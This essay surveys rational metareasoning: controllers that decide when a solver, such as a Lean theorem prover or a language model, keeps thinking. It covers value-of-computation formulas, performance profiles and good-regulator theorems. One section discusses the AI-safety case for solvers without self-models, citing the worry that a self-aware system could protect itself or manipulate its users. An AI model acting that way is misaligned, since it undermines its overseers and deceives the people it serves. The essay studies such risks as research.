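# Rational metareasoning and the self-model: what changes when a separate controller directs a solver's thinking

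## Solvers, controllers and the question about the self-model

Metareasoning is reasoning about which reasoning to do. A student who decides that one chapter needs another hour of study is doing it, and so is a chess program that picks which line of play to examine more deeply. Rational metareasoning, which artificial intelligence researchers developed from around 1990, treats each step of thinking as an action that uses time and computation and has an expected benefit. Choosing well among these steps requires information about how the thinking tends to go, such as how long an attempt takes and how often similar attempts succeed. Most people would call that information self-knowledge when a person does the choosing, but it is much less clear what to call it, or which program it belongs to, when one program directs the thinking of another.

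*Optimizing the Cost-Quality Tradeoff of Agentic Theorem Provers in Lean* (Rögnvaldsson, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple form of this arrangement, a system that writes proofs in Lean, a programming language whose compiler checks every step. One part of the system does the mathematics. A language model breaks the problem into lemmas (smaller claims from which the theorem would follow), a second model translates the lemmas into Lean, and a third tries to prove the theorem assuming the lemmas hold, then tries to prove the lemmas it used. Many attempts fail, and each one takes computing time. The other part of the system decides what to do after a failure. Once two attempts at the theorem or a lemma have failed, it chooses between one more attempt and giving up. If it gives up, the system discards the whole breakdown and starts on a new one.

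This second half makes two predictions about the first half and does no mathematics itself. It predicts the length of another attempt by averaging the lengths of the attempts so far at the same target. It predicts the chance of success with a logistic regression, a statistical formula that turns a weighted sum of inputs into a probability. The inputs are how similar the failed proofs are to one another, the share of the compiler's error messages that are distinct, and the number of attempts so far. The prover tries again if the predicted chance of success outweighs the predicted length, at an exchange rate that the user sets. This rule roughly approximates what the theory calls the value of computation: the expected improvement in the final decision from one more piece of thinking, minus its cost, which the rule measures by length.

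Rögnvaldsson and colleagues compared this with a version that allows every target the same maximum number of attempts. At equal solve rates, the program with the predictions needed 28.9% less computation on average. This figure could easily differ on other problems, because the test set had only 43, all of which a larger prover from the same family had reportedly solved already. The saving also varied with the information behind the predictions, which matters more here. It was 13.1% when the attempt count was the only input, and 62.0% when the experimenters supplied the true probability that the prover would solve the current target. The prover was the same in all these runs, so the differences came entirely from how well the other program could predict it.

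### Monitoring and control

The usual vocabulary for such systems comes from psychology. To explain how people steer their own learning and remembering, Nelson and Narens (1990), in *Metamemory*, distinguished an object level, where the learning and remembering happen, from a meta level, which supervises them. Below, the *solver* is the module that works on the task (their object level), and the *controller* is the module that decides which thinking the solver does next and when it stops (their meta level).

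Information flows between the solver and the controller in both directions. Monitoring carries information up from the solver and updates the controller's picture of the situation, even if only to show that time has passed and nothing has changed. Control runs downward and changes the solver's state or replaces the process it is running, which starts an action, lets one continue or ends it. A command brings back no information by itself, so a system that controls also needs monitoring as a separate channel. Nelson and Narens compare control and monitoring to speaking into a telephone handset and listening to it. In the Lean system, failed proofs and error messages travel up, and the order to try again or stop travels down.

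Their paper also sketches some arrangements that fall short of this. A mechanism might issue commands without feedback, or observe without power to act. Two parts might also inform and influence each other as equals, like two department chairmen discussing their departments, in which case neither is a meta level to the other. The prover with a fixed number of attempts comes close to commanding without feedback, since it registers only whether each attempt's proof compiled.

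### The asymmetry and the relocation claim

Nelson and Narens hold that in a proper two-level system, the controller contains a dynamic model of the solver, for example a mental simulation of it. They think a controller could not bring a changing process to a chosen goal without such a model, and cite a 1970 argument by the cyberneticians Conant and Ashby in support. The solver does not model the controller in turn: "the object-level has no model of the meta-level".

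*Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (Oh and Gobet, 2025) applies the same asymmetry to language models, proposing that a model assess a problem before it starts to answer. The paper reports no experiments, so it shows that the idea is still in use but gives no evidence that language models fit it. It also points to a link with rational metareasoning. Callaway and colleagues (2024) recast Nelson and Narens's account of memory search as a problem of costs and benefits and derived when a search should stop.

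The asymmetry suggests what can be called the relocation claim, which is that when a solver is given a separate controller, the self-model moves from the solver to the controller. A self-model here is a representation that a system has of itself and uses as being about itself. Cox and Raja (2008) come closest to stating the relocation claim outright in *Metareasoning*, where they write that "[a]t the meta-level, an agent must have a model of itself" so that it can represent what it has learned from experience and choose well among ways of reasoning.

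But the asymmetry is not enough to establish the relocation claim. Although it rules out the solver having a model of the *controller*, the solver may still have a model of itself, in which case nothing has moved out of it. Nelson and Narens also proposed the asymmetry as one of the principles of a framework and had not measured it, so it has to be checked for each pair of programs.

Another difficulty is that Nelson and Narens were describing a single mind. In their account, the meta level's model of the object level is self-knowledge because both levels belong to one person. When the solver and controller are separate programs, the controller seems to hold a model of something else. A *solver model* is whatever the controller holds that predicts how the solver will behave, and the term leaves open whether this is a self-model.

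Solver models also differ enormously in richness. For a full agent, Cox and Raja have in mind a model of its mental and physical capacities and its relations to the other agents it deals with. But they fit much simpler systems into the same two-level diagram. In the simplest, a planner always has a best plan so far, and the controller only decides whether the gain from more planning would outweigh the loss from delay. Meta-AQUA, a story-understanding program that keeps a trace of its own reasoning, is near the other end. When one of its explanations fails, it uses the trace to work out why the reasoning went wrong and sets learning goals for itself. Both the planner and Meta-AQUA have a controller that holds some information about a solver, but it would be odd to say that they contain self-models in the same sense.

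### Why leave the self-model out, and why keep it

The wish for a solver without a self-model comes mostly from AI safety. In *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle*, Byrnes (2019) proposed a question-answering system whose model of the world does not include itself. He thought that a system unaware of its own existence would have no basis for protecting itself or manipulating its users. A commenter replied that nobody knows how to build one, and Byrnes later added a note to *Self-Supervised Learning and AGI Safety*, the post that replaced the proposal, saying that the direction no longer excited him. The original proposal allowed that such a system might need a mechanism to direct its attention, which Byrnes thought programmers could build by hand. That mechanism would be a controller, as in the two-module design, and it would direct the solver's thinking without requiring the solver to represent itself.

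Capable reasoning on a long task, however, seems to require that the solver, or something acting on its behalf, judge whether it is making progress and whether the task is beyond it. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026) reviews the research on language models that monitor and regulate their own processing. The benefits it lists include checking whether a chosen strategy works, asking for help at the right moment and declining questions that the model cannot answer. It also finds that the field has no settled definition of metacognition in language models, and that studies reach different conclusions about how much of it the models have.

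An experiment that Nelson and Narens report illustrates how much bad judgements of this sort can hurt people's recall. Nelson and Leonesio told college students to study each item until they were sure they would recall it on a coming test, but the students then recalled 49% of the items. On the two-level account, they stopped studying an item when their sense of having learned it reached the level they were aiming for, and that sense was badly inaccurate.

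Strong solvers don't necessarily use judgements about themselves. *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (Cacioli, 2026) tested 20 language models on 524 items and, after they answered, asked them whether to keep or withdraw each answer. A model that tracks its own errors should withdraw wrong answers more often than right ones. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the gap between the two withdrawal rates was 39.4 percentage points, averaged over five tasks. Five other models had a gap near zero and kept at least 95% of their answers on those tasks. One of them, Gemini 3 Flash, had the highest overall score in the study. Each model went through the items only once, so the individual numbers are rough. A model that keeps all its answers may still register its errors internally but fail to act on them, which is the interpretation Cacioli leans towards.

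This result partly supports the two-module design and partly complicates it. A model can evidently answer short questions very well without acting on any judgement of its own reliability, so perhaps a separate controller could supply that judgement. But several of the models could tell their wrong answers from their right ones without a controller, so a solver built from one of them would already have some self-knowledge.

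### Moved, removed or duplicated

Suppose a designer adds a controller to a solver, hoping to get a solver with no self-model. Three results seem possible.

The self-model may be *moved* to the controller, as the relocation claim predicts. The solver then has no self-model, and the controller's model of the solver is rich enough to count as the system's model of itself.

It may be *removed*. The solver has none, and what the controller holds is too thin to count either. The Lean system that Rögnvaldsson and colleagues built is a fair candidate. Its controller predicts success from three numbers, and nothing in the formula marks the prover as part of the same system as the controller. The solver's side looks clean too. The prover receives a statement to prove, a sketch of the argument and the lemmas that it may rely on. It receives nothing about its own earlier failures, so the record of those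 failures sits with the controller alone. (The prover's trained weights might still encode something about its own abilities. The experiments had a different purpose and do not bear on this.)

Alternatively, the self-model may be *duplicated*, with the controller and the solver each keeping a model of the solver. *Maestro* (Li, Shui and colleagues, 2026) describes a Lean system that tends toward this arrangement. Several provers work in parallel under a coordinator with access to the whole proof. The coordinator can retry a lemma with better guidance, correct a false lemma or discard a branch of the plan, but it can't choose among these knowing only that an attempt failed. So a prover that fails has to report what it tried, why that did not work, and its assessment of whether the problem is local or lies in the wider plan. On long runs, the provers also report at intervals their own assessment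 of whether they are stuck.

Some of what the provers report is plain mathematics. For example, a prover that believes a lemma is false returns a counterexample that it has checked in Lean. A report of being stuck, however, is the solver's own judgement about its progress. With Claude Opus 5 as the underlying model, the system found its own proofs of 34 of the 48 research-level theorems in a June 2026 collection, against 19 for the same model in its ordinary coding agent. That comparison is weak evidence that duplication helps, because it doesn't separate the effect of the provers' reports from the effect of everything else the coordinator does. The system does suggest why designers might introduce duplication without planning to. A controller that can only retry or stop needs just a few statistics, but one with many possible responses needs to find out what went wrong, and the solver is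 the obvious source of that information.

In a mixed case, the solver keeps its self-model, and the controller's model of the solver has too little detail to count as a second one. Adding the controller then leaves the self-model unchanged. For a designer who wanted the self-model out of the solver, this is no better than duplication, so the two cases can be treated together.

The two questions to answer are which of these results occurs when people build such systems and whether it makes the system safer. Answering the first doesn't settle the second. If the self-model has moved, it is still in the system, and safety depends largely on what the controller can do with it. If the self-model is gone, the system may have lost some capability along with the danger, since the Lean controller saved less computation when it had less information.

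## How the value of a computation is calculated

Rational metareasoning defines exactly what a controller needs to know about its solver, using an idea that decision theorists first applied to evidence. In 1966 Ronald Howard calculated what a piece of evidence is worth to someone making a choice as the expected improvement in that choice. Two years later, according to *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2014), Matheson extended the idea to computation, and I. J. Good independently proposed it for chess programs. A program examining a line of play is like someone paying for a survey, except that the program already has all the facts and lacks only the time to work out what they imply.

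Two groups built working systems on this idea in the late 1980s. *Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources* (Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman, 1989) defined the expected value of computation and used it to control medical reasoning. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed the same quantity for game-playing programs, and their *Principles of metareasoning* (1991) became the standard reference for the theory.

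### The formula

In the notation of later papers, the value of a computation is:

VOC(c, b) = E[ max_a E(U(a) | b′) ] − max_a E(U(a) | b) − cost(c)

Here b is the present state of belief, a set of probabilities about whatever matters for the decision. The letter a stands for an action the system could take in the world, such as a move in a game or an answer to hand in, and U(a) is how good that action turns out to be. E(U(a) | b) is how good the action looks given the present beliefs, and max_a picks out the action that looks best. The computation c is one more step of thinking, and cost(c) is the cost of that step in the same units as U. The step leads to a new state of belief, b′. Nobody knows b′ in advance, so the outer E averages over the possibilities, weighting each by P(b′ | c, b), the probability that step c, starting from b, leads to b′.

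The value of a computation is the expected improvement in the decision minus a penalty for doing the computation. Suppose a program must choose between move A, with an estimated winning chance of 0.50, and move B, with 0.40. It can examine B further, at a penalty of 0.05. The program assigns probability one third to B's estimate rising to 0.70 and two thirds to its falling to 0.25. If the estimate rises, the program switches to B and gains 0.20; otherwise it still plays A and gains nothing. The expected gain is therefore about 0.067. Subtracting the penalty leaves about 0.017, so the examination is just worth doing.

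Averaged over the possible results, B's estimate after the examination is still 0.40, but the actual result is expected to move it up or down. The examination has value only because it might raise the estimate above 0.50 and so change the choice. If it could never do that, it would have no value, however much information it provided about B.

Most of the terms in the formula describe the task or the penalty for taking time, but P(b′ | c, b) describes what a step of thinking does. This term is the solver model, which the controller uses to predict what the solver is likely to believe after step c, before the solver takes that step. *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning* (Russell and Wefald, 1989) similarly describes the value of a search step as following "directly from a model of the base-level problem-solver", where the base level is the solver.

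For this model, Russell and Wefald's program for the board game Othello used only statistics about the relative value of the best move available from a position, which indicate how much a deeper look is likely to change an estimate. *Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control* (Russell, 2013), a paper from around 1990 that went online much later, describes the control loop and an improved version of the program. The program repeatedly performs the computation with the highest value, after a deduction for the time it takes, until no computation has a positive net value. It then makes the move that looks best. Against a standard search six moves deep, it won six games out of eight while examining about 76,000 positions to the standard program's 4.6 million. Eight games are weak evidence of playing strength. But the two programs used the same function to evaluate positions, so the roughly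 sixtyfold reduction in positions examined must have come from choosing them better.

With two modules, b can describe the beliefs of either the solver or the controller. In Othello, b describes the solver's estimates of the moves, which the controller reads. In the Lean system, b is closer to the controller's estimate of whether the prover will succeed. The formula works in both cases, provided that P describes how the relevant belief changes. A controller can therefore use it even if the solver does not estimate its own reliability.

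### Thinking as a sequence of decisions

The formula calculates the value of a step as if the system would act immediately afterwards. But some steps are worthwhile only because of the later steps they make possible. To account for such steps, Hay and colleagues treat the control of thinking as a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of choices made in sequence. At each point, the process is in some state and the decision-maker picks an action. The decision-maker then receives a reward, and the process moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action.

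In the metalevel version, the states are states of belief, and the actions are computations plus an action that stops the thinking. Each computation has a negative reward for the resources it uses. The reward for stopping is the expected utility of the action that looks best at that point. The solver's behaviour enters only through the probabilities of moving from one state to another, which are again P(b′ | c, b). The controller is the policy, the rule that chooses a computation or the stopping action in each state.

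In the simplest example, there are several options that each succeed with an unknown frequency, and each computation simulates one option once. If every frequency is equally likely beforehand, an option's estimated success rate after s successes and f failures is (s + 1)/(s + f + 2), which is also the probability that its next simulation succeeds. The controller can therefore know every transition probability exactly, because the solver only runs simulations.

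The full value of a computation is the improvement expected from performing it and then continuing in the best way, minus the cost of the whole sequence. The stopping rule is to act once no computation has positive value. To calculate the full value, the controller must predict its own later choices as well as the solver's behaviour. Russell and Wefald avoided this by treating each computation as the last. A controller that does this is *myopic*, and the formula in the previous section gives the myopic value.

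Russell and Wefald themselves called this assumption untenable in general. *Learning to select computations* (Callaway, Gul and colleagues, 2017) gives an example in which the failure is easy to check by hand. An emergency manager must decide whether to evacuate a city in a tornado's path, and can first run simulations of the damage. Evacuating costs 1, and failing to evacuate a city that the tornado hits costs 20, so evacuation is right whenever the chance of a hit is above 0.05. The chance is initially 0.10, so without running any simulations the manager evacuates.

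One simulation that shows no serious damage lowers the chance of such damage to 0.05, exactly the break-even point, and one that shows damage raises it. The manager can't do better than evacuating immediately in either case, so a single simulation is worth nothing, and a myopic controller would stop if simulating carried any penalty. But two harmless results in a row lower the chance to about 0.033. Staying put then has an expected loss of 0.67, a third less than evacuating. The probability of two harmless results is 0.855, so the pair of simulations is worth about 0.285, which the myopic controller would miss.

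Hay and colleagues prove that the myopic controller can only err by stopping too early, because whenever it would continue thinking, so would the best possible controller. They also show that stopping is optimal if the myopic controller would stop now and in every state that further thinking could lead to. The typical case is diminishing returns, where each step helps less than the one before.

On average, an optimal controller performs at most as many computations as the value of perfect information divided by the cost of one computation. If knowing everything at once would be worth 0.40 and each computation costs 0.05, the average is at most eight. Individual runs can be much longer. In one example, the evidence can keep returning to an even balance, so the number of computations in a run has no upper limit.

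These results all assume that the controller has the right transition probabilities. If its model of the solver is wrong, a myopic controller could easily let the solver think for too long.

### Learning how far to look ahead

Nobody can compute the full value exactly except in small problems, because the number of possible sequences of computations grows too quickly. Callaway and colleagues proposed learning an approximation to it. As long as more computation never makes decisions worse on average, the full benefit of thinking should lie between two quantities that are easier to calculate. The lower one is the myopic benefit (VOI₁ below), which is the myopic value before subtracting the cost. The upper one is the value of perfect information (VPI), the benefit of learning everything relevant immediately. Their estimate is a weighted mixture:

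VOC ≈ w₁ · VOI₁ + w₂ · VPI + w₃ · VPI_sub − w₄ · cost

VPI_sub is the benefit of perfect information about only the parts of the problem that the computation bears on. The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ add up to 1. The fourth weight is at least 1, so that when the controller evaluates a step, it can also count against it the further steps it is likely to lead to. A search procedure tries different weights over thousands of simulated runs and keeps those that yield the highest reward. This is feasible because only three of the four weights can vary independently.

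On the problem of choosing which options to simulate, the learned controller achieved 99.1% of the best possible performance. Its average score was 0.654, against 0.60 for the myopic controller. A general-purpose neural network, which had to learn the control rule by trial and error without these quantities, scored 0.58 after more than 200,000 practice runs. (Controllers of that sort, trained without an explicit model, are a separate subject.)

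Callaway and colleagues also examined how the best-fitting weights changed with the penalty for each step of thinking, in a simpler problem about when to stop. At a penalty of 0.1 per step, the myopic value alone matched the full value exactly. At 0.001, the value of perfect information received a weight of 0.76 and the myopic value 0.46. This makes sense, because a controller needs to consider where further steps might lead when it can take many of them, but loses nothing by being myopic when it can take only one.

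The learning, however, covers only how to combine the quantities. The controller still needs P(b′ | c, b) to calculate them, and the experimenters could supply P exactly because the solver was a simple simulated process. Callaway and colleagues list as a limitation their assumption that the metareasoner has "an exact model of its own computational architecture". No one has such a model of a large language model. Consul, Heindrich and colleagues (2021) also report, in *Improving Human Decision-Making by Discovering Efficient Strategies for Hierarchical Planning*, that the method's running time grows exponentially with the number of locations in a planning problem. They made larger problems manageable by choosing a goal first and then planning only the route to it.

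### Performance profiles

A controller can also work with far less than a full P. If the solver is an anytime algorithm, which always has some answer ready and tends to improve it with time, the controller needs only the expected quality of the answer after each amount of thinking. This curve is called a *performance profile*, and it is the least detailed solver model in regular use. If the curve flattens out over time, the controller lets the solver run until the quality gained from another second is worth less than the time. *Intelligence Under Time Constraints* (2026), which traces the history of such methods, credits Zilberstein's 1996 work for this way of describing algorithms.

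The medical system that Horvitz and colleagues built shows that a small amount of computation can be enough for a decision. In their example, a 75-year-old woman in intensive care suddenly has trouble breathing, and the program must recommend for or against a mechanical ventilator. The recommendation depends on the probability that she is in respiratory failure, which the program computes from a network of 37 linked medical variables. One way of dividing the calculation gives 144 subproblems that each take about 12 seconds on the computer of the time, so a complete answer would take nearly half an hour, which may be longer than the patient can wait.

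As the solver works through the subproblems, it reports upper and lower bounds on the probability that move closer together. Horvitz and colleagues found that, for a typical query, the gap between the bounds halved about every 36 seconds, so a gap of 1 shrank to about 0.25 after 72 seconds. The controller uses this rate to estimate where the bounds might be after more computing and whether they might then favour a different recommendation. Because the final answer could lie anywhere in the current gap, the controller treats all positions as equally likely. If both bounds are already on the same side of the threshold for treatment, further computing has no value and the program should give its recommendation.

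The solver model here is essentially one number, the halving time. It contains nothing about medicine or about how the solver calculates. Horvitz and colleagues obtained it by timing the solver, and they call such knowledge an incomplete characterisation of problem-solving performance.

Current work on language models uses similar measurements. *Conformal Thinking* (Wang, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) builds on the fact that a reasoning model's accuracy over a set of questions rises with the number of tokens (pieces of text) it may generate. The user states an acceptable error rate, and the method uses a validation set of sample questions to set the thresholds at which the model stops reasoning. Because the thresholds are based on the model's performance on the sample, their reliability depends on how closely later questions resemble it.

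### A solver model with two numbers

In this example, a solver answers a question and can then review its answer for as many rounds as the controller allows. Its current answer is right with probability 0.60. A right answer is worth 1 and a wrong one is worth 0, and each further round subtracts 0.05 from that value. In each round, the solver keeps a right answer with probability 0.95 and corrects a wrong one with probability 0.40.

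After one round, the probability of a right answer is 0.60 × 0.95 + 0.40 × 0.40 = 0.73. The controller repeats the calculation for each later round:

| Round | Probability before | Probability after | Gain | Gain minus cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.13 | +0.08 |
| 2 | 0.73 | 0.8015 | 0.0715 | +0.0215 |
| 3 | 0.8015 | 0.8408 | 0.0393 | −0.0107 |

The controller stops after two rounds because the gain from a third would be too small to justify the computation. The controller is myopic, meaning it looks only one round ahead, but this does no harm here because each gain is only 0.55 times the previous one, so later rounds would add even less. The state of belief b is the controller's probability that the current answer is right, and b′ is calculated from b. The solver model consists of two numbers, 0.95 and 0.40, which generate the column of probabilities, called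 a performance profile.

*Confidence v.s. Critique* (2024) divided the ability of language models to correct themselves into the same two probabilities, and *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) used them to derive how accuracy changes over repeated rounds. There, the probability of a right answer approaches a ceiling equal to the repair rate divided by the sum of the repair rate and the chance of spoiling a right answer. For the numbers above, the ceiling is 0.40/0.45, or about 0.89, so no amount of extra thinking would make the solver fully reliable. The derivation assumes that the solver is given only its latest answer in each round. If it were also given its earlier attempts, the two probabilities might change from round to round, and the controller would need a richer model.

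Under the stopping rule, another round is worth running whenever the probability of a right answer is below about 0.78, however many rounds remain. *When Should an In-Context Learner Expand Its Hypothesis Space?* (2026) mentions a similar result by Hammar and colleagues (2026), who treated repeated refinement as a stopping problem and also found a threshold that does not depend on the number of rounds remaining.

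If the controller uses a repair rate of 0.15 when the true rate is 0.40, it predicts that a round will raise the probability from 0.60 to only 0.63. That gain of 0.03 is less than the cost of the round, so the controller stops immediately. It forgoes net gains of 0.08 and 0.0215 from the two rounds, about 0.10 in total. The solver and the controller's rule both work correctly here, and the loss comes from the wrong repair rate.

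Errors in the other direction matter less in this example. Any assumed repair rate from about 0.26 to 0.77 leads to the same two rounds. Above that, the controller stops after one round because it calculates that the answer is probably already right, and it loses only 0.02. The controller gets no feedback on whether an answer is right, so it uses the solver model both to predict the gain from the next round and to estimate what earlier rounds achieved.

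A designer could estimate the two numbers by running the solver on questions with known answers and counting how often it spoils a correct answer or repairs a wrong one. But averages hide differences between questions. Suppose the repair rate is 0.80 for half the questions and zero for the other half, with everything else as before. The average repair rate is still 0.40, and the prediction for the first round, 0.73, is exactly right. But after that round the solver has already fixed most of what it can fix. The second round raises average accuracy only to 0.7375, and the net gain from both rounds is about 0.04, when the controller predicted 0.10. A controller that could distinguish the two kinds of question would gain 0.12, by stopping immediately on those the solver can't repair and after one round on the others. This is probably partly why the Lean controller saved so much less when the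 number of attempts was its only information.

### Training the trade-off into the solver

All of these methods keep their model of the solver separate from the solver itself, at least in theory. In *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024) instead trained a language model to weigh the benefits of thinking against the computation it uses, without a second module.

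For each training question, the model wrote four chains of reasoning. A chain's score was how much it raised the log probability that the model gave to the correct answer, minus a penalty proportional to the chain's length. De Sabbata and colleagues then trained the model to produce reasoning like the chains that scored above the average for their question. They repeated this for five rounds with two small models from Meta's Llama family, with 3 and 8 billion parameters, and compared the results with STaR, a similar method that selects chains only by whether the answer is correct.

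De Sabbata and colleagues' method used 23% fewer tokens than STaR on the smaller model and 32% fewer on the larger one, with accuracy at least as high on the four kinds of task in the training data. They also separated the questions that the models could answer without any reasoning from those that they could not. The smaller model's reasoning chains were 50% shorter on the easy questions than on the hard ones, compared with 34% under STaR. For the larger model, the two figures were nearly equal, at 36.0% and 35.9%. The larger model therefore learned to think less, but the experiment doesn't show that it became better than the STaR model at choosing which questions to think about longer.

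The score resembles the value of computation, but the training procedure calculates it after the computation, using the correct answer. Nothing in the system calculates it after training, so there is no P(b′ | c, b) to inspect. If the model can predict whether thinking will help, that ability is in the same parameters that do the thinking. This works against a designer who wants a solver without a self-model. *MetaCtrl* (2026) argues for controlling reasoning while it happens, with a method that is not "encoded into the reasoner itself".

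More recent reasoning models haven't clearly solved the problem by themselves. *When Should an In-Context Learner Expand Its Hypothesis Space?* cites a finding by Fan and colleagues (2026) that such models respond only weakly to how many points each question is worth when they divide a shared token budget among questions. A separate controller is easier to correct. If it assumes a repair rate of 0.15 and the true rate is 0.40, someone can change the number, whereas a trained solver that makes the same misjudgement has to be retrained.

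## Whether good control requires a model of what is controlled

The controllers described so far contain a model of the solver because their designers included one, so these examples don't show whether a controller needs one. Nelson and Narens thought it did, citing a theorem about regulators, which are devices such as thermostats that keep some outcome steady. If the theorem supported their view, anyone who built a good controller for a solver would also be building a model of the solver, even unintentionally.

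### The good regulator theorem

The theorem comes from *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (Conant and Ashby, 1970), which presented modelling as compulsory for anyone who has to regulate a system. An engineer who had to regulate the traffic around an airport could therefore start by building a model of it, without worrying that the effort might be useless.

The proof concerns a system, a regulator and an outcome that depends on both. Conant and Ashby give the example of a hunter shooting at a pheasant. The bird's flight is part of the system, the hunter's brain is the regulator, and the outcome is a hit or a miss. They count a regulator as successful if the entropy of the outcome is as low as possible. Entropy measures how spread out the outcome's probabilities are and is zero when the same outcome always occurs.

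Suppose a regulator responds to one state of the system in two ways at random, and the two responses lead to different outcomes. It could lower the entropy by always choosing the response whose outcome is more common overall, so it is not optimal. An optimal regulator therefore gets only one outcome from each state. It might still choose at random between responses that lead to the same outcome, but Conant and Ashby regard that as unnecessary complexity. Without it, the regulator has exactly one response to each state, which is all they mean by calling it a model.

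That definition of a model is too weak to support the title's claim. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) objects that a regulator could meet the definition by responding to every state in the same way. By this standard, a controller that always stopped the solver after one attempt, whatever the attempt looked like, could count as a model of the solver.

The word "every" is also wrong, since Conant and Ashby themselves concede that an unnecessarily complex regulator can be just as successful without being a model. *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) notes that two blog posts, by John Baez in 2016 and John Wentworth in 2021, had already pointed out that Conant and Ashby's proof does not establish what their title claims. Baez got stuck on their paper because it does not clearly state its hypotheses and conclusion.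 Wentworth objected that the regulator in the proof sees the system's state directly, so it has nothing to work out. Low entropy is also an odd measure of success, since a thermostat that heated every room to 60 °C would score perfectly.

### A regulator that does not know its task in advance

Wentworth also repaired the theorem, in two steps. In the first, the regulator receives only evidence about the system's state, and it maximizes expected utility instead of minimizing entropy. Two pieces of evidence that support the same probabilities for the state present the same problem, so the simplest optimal regulator responds to both in the same way. It therefore behaves as if it first computed the probabilities and then acted on them. But a table listing the right response to each piece of evidence would behave identically without computing any probabilities.

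In the second step, the information comes in two parts. After the first part, the regulator stores a record and loses access to the original evidence. The second part then determines which task the regulator faces. Wentworth requires the tasks to be varied enough that whenever two pieces of evidence support different probabilities, the best response differs on at least one task. The record must also contain as little information as possible.

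Under these conditions the record has to be a model in something like the ordinary sense. It must differ between two pieces of evidence that support different probabilities for the system's states, because otherwise the regulator would respond wrongly to one of them on some task. A record that also distinguished between pieces of evidence supporting the same probabilities would contain more than it needed to. So the record must match those probabilities exactly, although it can encode them in any form.

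The Lean controller illustrates the effect of the added condition. If the exchange rate between success and computation never changed, the controller could reduce everything it had observed about a target to a decision to try again or give up. But the user sets the rate. A controller that had to summarise the failed attempts before it learned the rate would need to keep the ratio of the predicted chance of success to the predicted length, because the ratio at which trying again becomes worthwhile is different for each rate. This one number is enough only because the tasks differ in just one respect.

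### Models that an observer can attribute

Virgo and colleagues instead kept the word "every" and changed what it means to have a model. In their deterministic setup, an agent's internal state determines its action. The environment changes in response and produces a sensor reading, which determines how the agent's state changes. An observer decides which combinations of agent state and environment state are good, for example all those in which a room is between 19 and 25 °C. The agent is a good regulator if there is some group of good combinations that the agent and environment never leave once they are in it.

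The observer can use this group to attribute beliefs to the agent. In each of its states, the agent "believes" that the environment is in one of the states the group pairs with that state. These beliefs change sensibly as the agent acts and receives readings. If the environment starts in one of the believed states, its new state must be among those paired with the agent's new state, because the two never leave the group. The new belief therefore can't rule out anything that is still possible. It may be vaguer than the evidence allows, which Virgo and colleagues treat as forgetting.

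Virgo and colleagues prove that every good regulator has an interpretation of this kind. Unlike a related result by Baltieri and colleagues (2025), their proof doesn't require the agent to observe its environment completely. But the model may be trivial. A doorstop is a good regulator of a door, but it has only one state, so the belief that an observer attributes to it never changes. At the other extreme is a detective, whose beliefs change with each suspect eliminated. Most systems are somewhere in between, and Virgo and colleagues don't provide a way to measure where. They also reject Conant and Ashby's advice that a designer should always start by building a model.

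A controller can be nearly as simple as the doorstop. For example, a timer that stops the solver after ten minutes is a good regulator if the observer counts a situation as good whenever the solver has run for ten minutes or less. After four minutes, the observer can attribute to the timer the belief that the solver has been running for four minutes. This belief is true and changes over time, but it contains nothing about the task or how well the solver is doing. If the observer also required a correct answer, the timer would probably no longer be a good regulator.

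This theorem implies that every good controller has a model of the solver, but it defines "model" so broadly that the result gives a designer almost no guidance. The model also depends on where the observer draws the boundary between agent and environment, which is awkward when the question is whether the solver and its controller are one system or two.

### Recovering a model from an agent's choices

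In a stronger result, Richens and colleagues proved that if an agent is competent enough at enough goals, its choices reveal how its environment works.

The environment has a finite number of states. When the agent takes action a in state s, the environment moves to state s′ with probability Pₛₛ′(a). These probabilities stay the same over time. The agent can see which state it is in, has at least two actions, and can get from any state to any other through some sequence of actions. A world model is an estimate of all the transition probabilities whose error is bounded.

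A simple goal is to reach a certain state, or to take a certain action in that state, either immediately, at the next step or eventually. A goal can also be a sequence of simple goals, called sub-goals, or a choice between such sequences. For example, a robot's goal might be either to repair a machine in a fixed series of steps or to find an engineer and report the fault. The *depth* of a goal, n, is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence.

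A *goal-conditioned agent* is a rule that takes a goal and the history so far and returns an action. It has a *failure rate* of δ if, on every goal up to depth n, its probability of success is at least 1 − δ times the highest probability any agent could achieve. For example, if the best possible agent would succeed 60% of the time, an agent with a failure rate of 0.1 must succeed at least 54% of the time. The definition makes no assumption about how the agent works or was trained.

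The theorem is that the choices of such an agent determine an estimate P̂ of each transition probability, with an error of at most:

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For a transition with a true probability of 0.4, the limits are:

| Goal depth n | Failure rate 0.1 | Failure rate 0.9 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 11 | 0.23 | 0.69 |
| 101 | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| 1,001 | 0.02 | 0.07 |

Greater depth can offset a much lower success rate. An agent that achieves a tenth of the best possible success rate at depth 1,001 must encode this probability about as accurately as one that achieves nine tenths of it at depth 101.

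The proof recovers the probabilities by offering the agent a choice between two bets. Both require it to return to state s N times and take action a each time. The agent wins the first bet if the environment moves to s′ at most k times, and the second if it does so more than k times. The agent's first action commits it to one of the bets, so an onlooker can see which it has chosen. As k rises, the first bet becomes easier to win and the second harder, so the agent switches from the second to the first. The value of k at which it switches is close to the number of moves to s′ that it should expect, and dividing that value by N gives an estimate of the probability of moving to s′.

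With five repetitions and a true probability of 0.4, there is a 0.34 chance of at most one move to s′ and a 0.68 chance of at most two. An agent with a failure rate of 0.1 must therefore choose the second bet (more than k moves) at k = 1 and the first (at most k moves) at k = 2, because the wrong choice would roughly halve its chance of winning. The switch at k = 2 gives an estimate of 2/5, or 0.4, which equals the true probability. The exact match is partly luck, since an optimal agent would switch at the same point for any probability between about 0.31 and 0.50. More repetitions narrow that range but require a deeper goal. N repetitions give a depth of 2N + 1, which is 11 for five repetitions and 101 for fifty.

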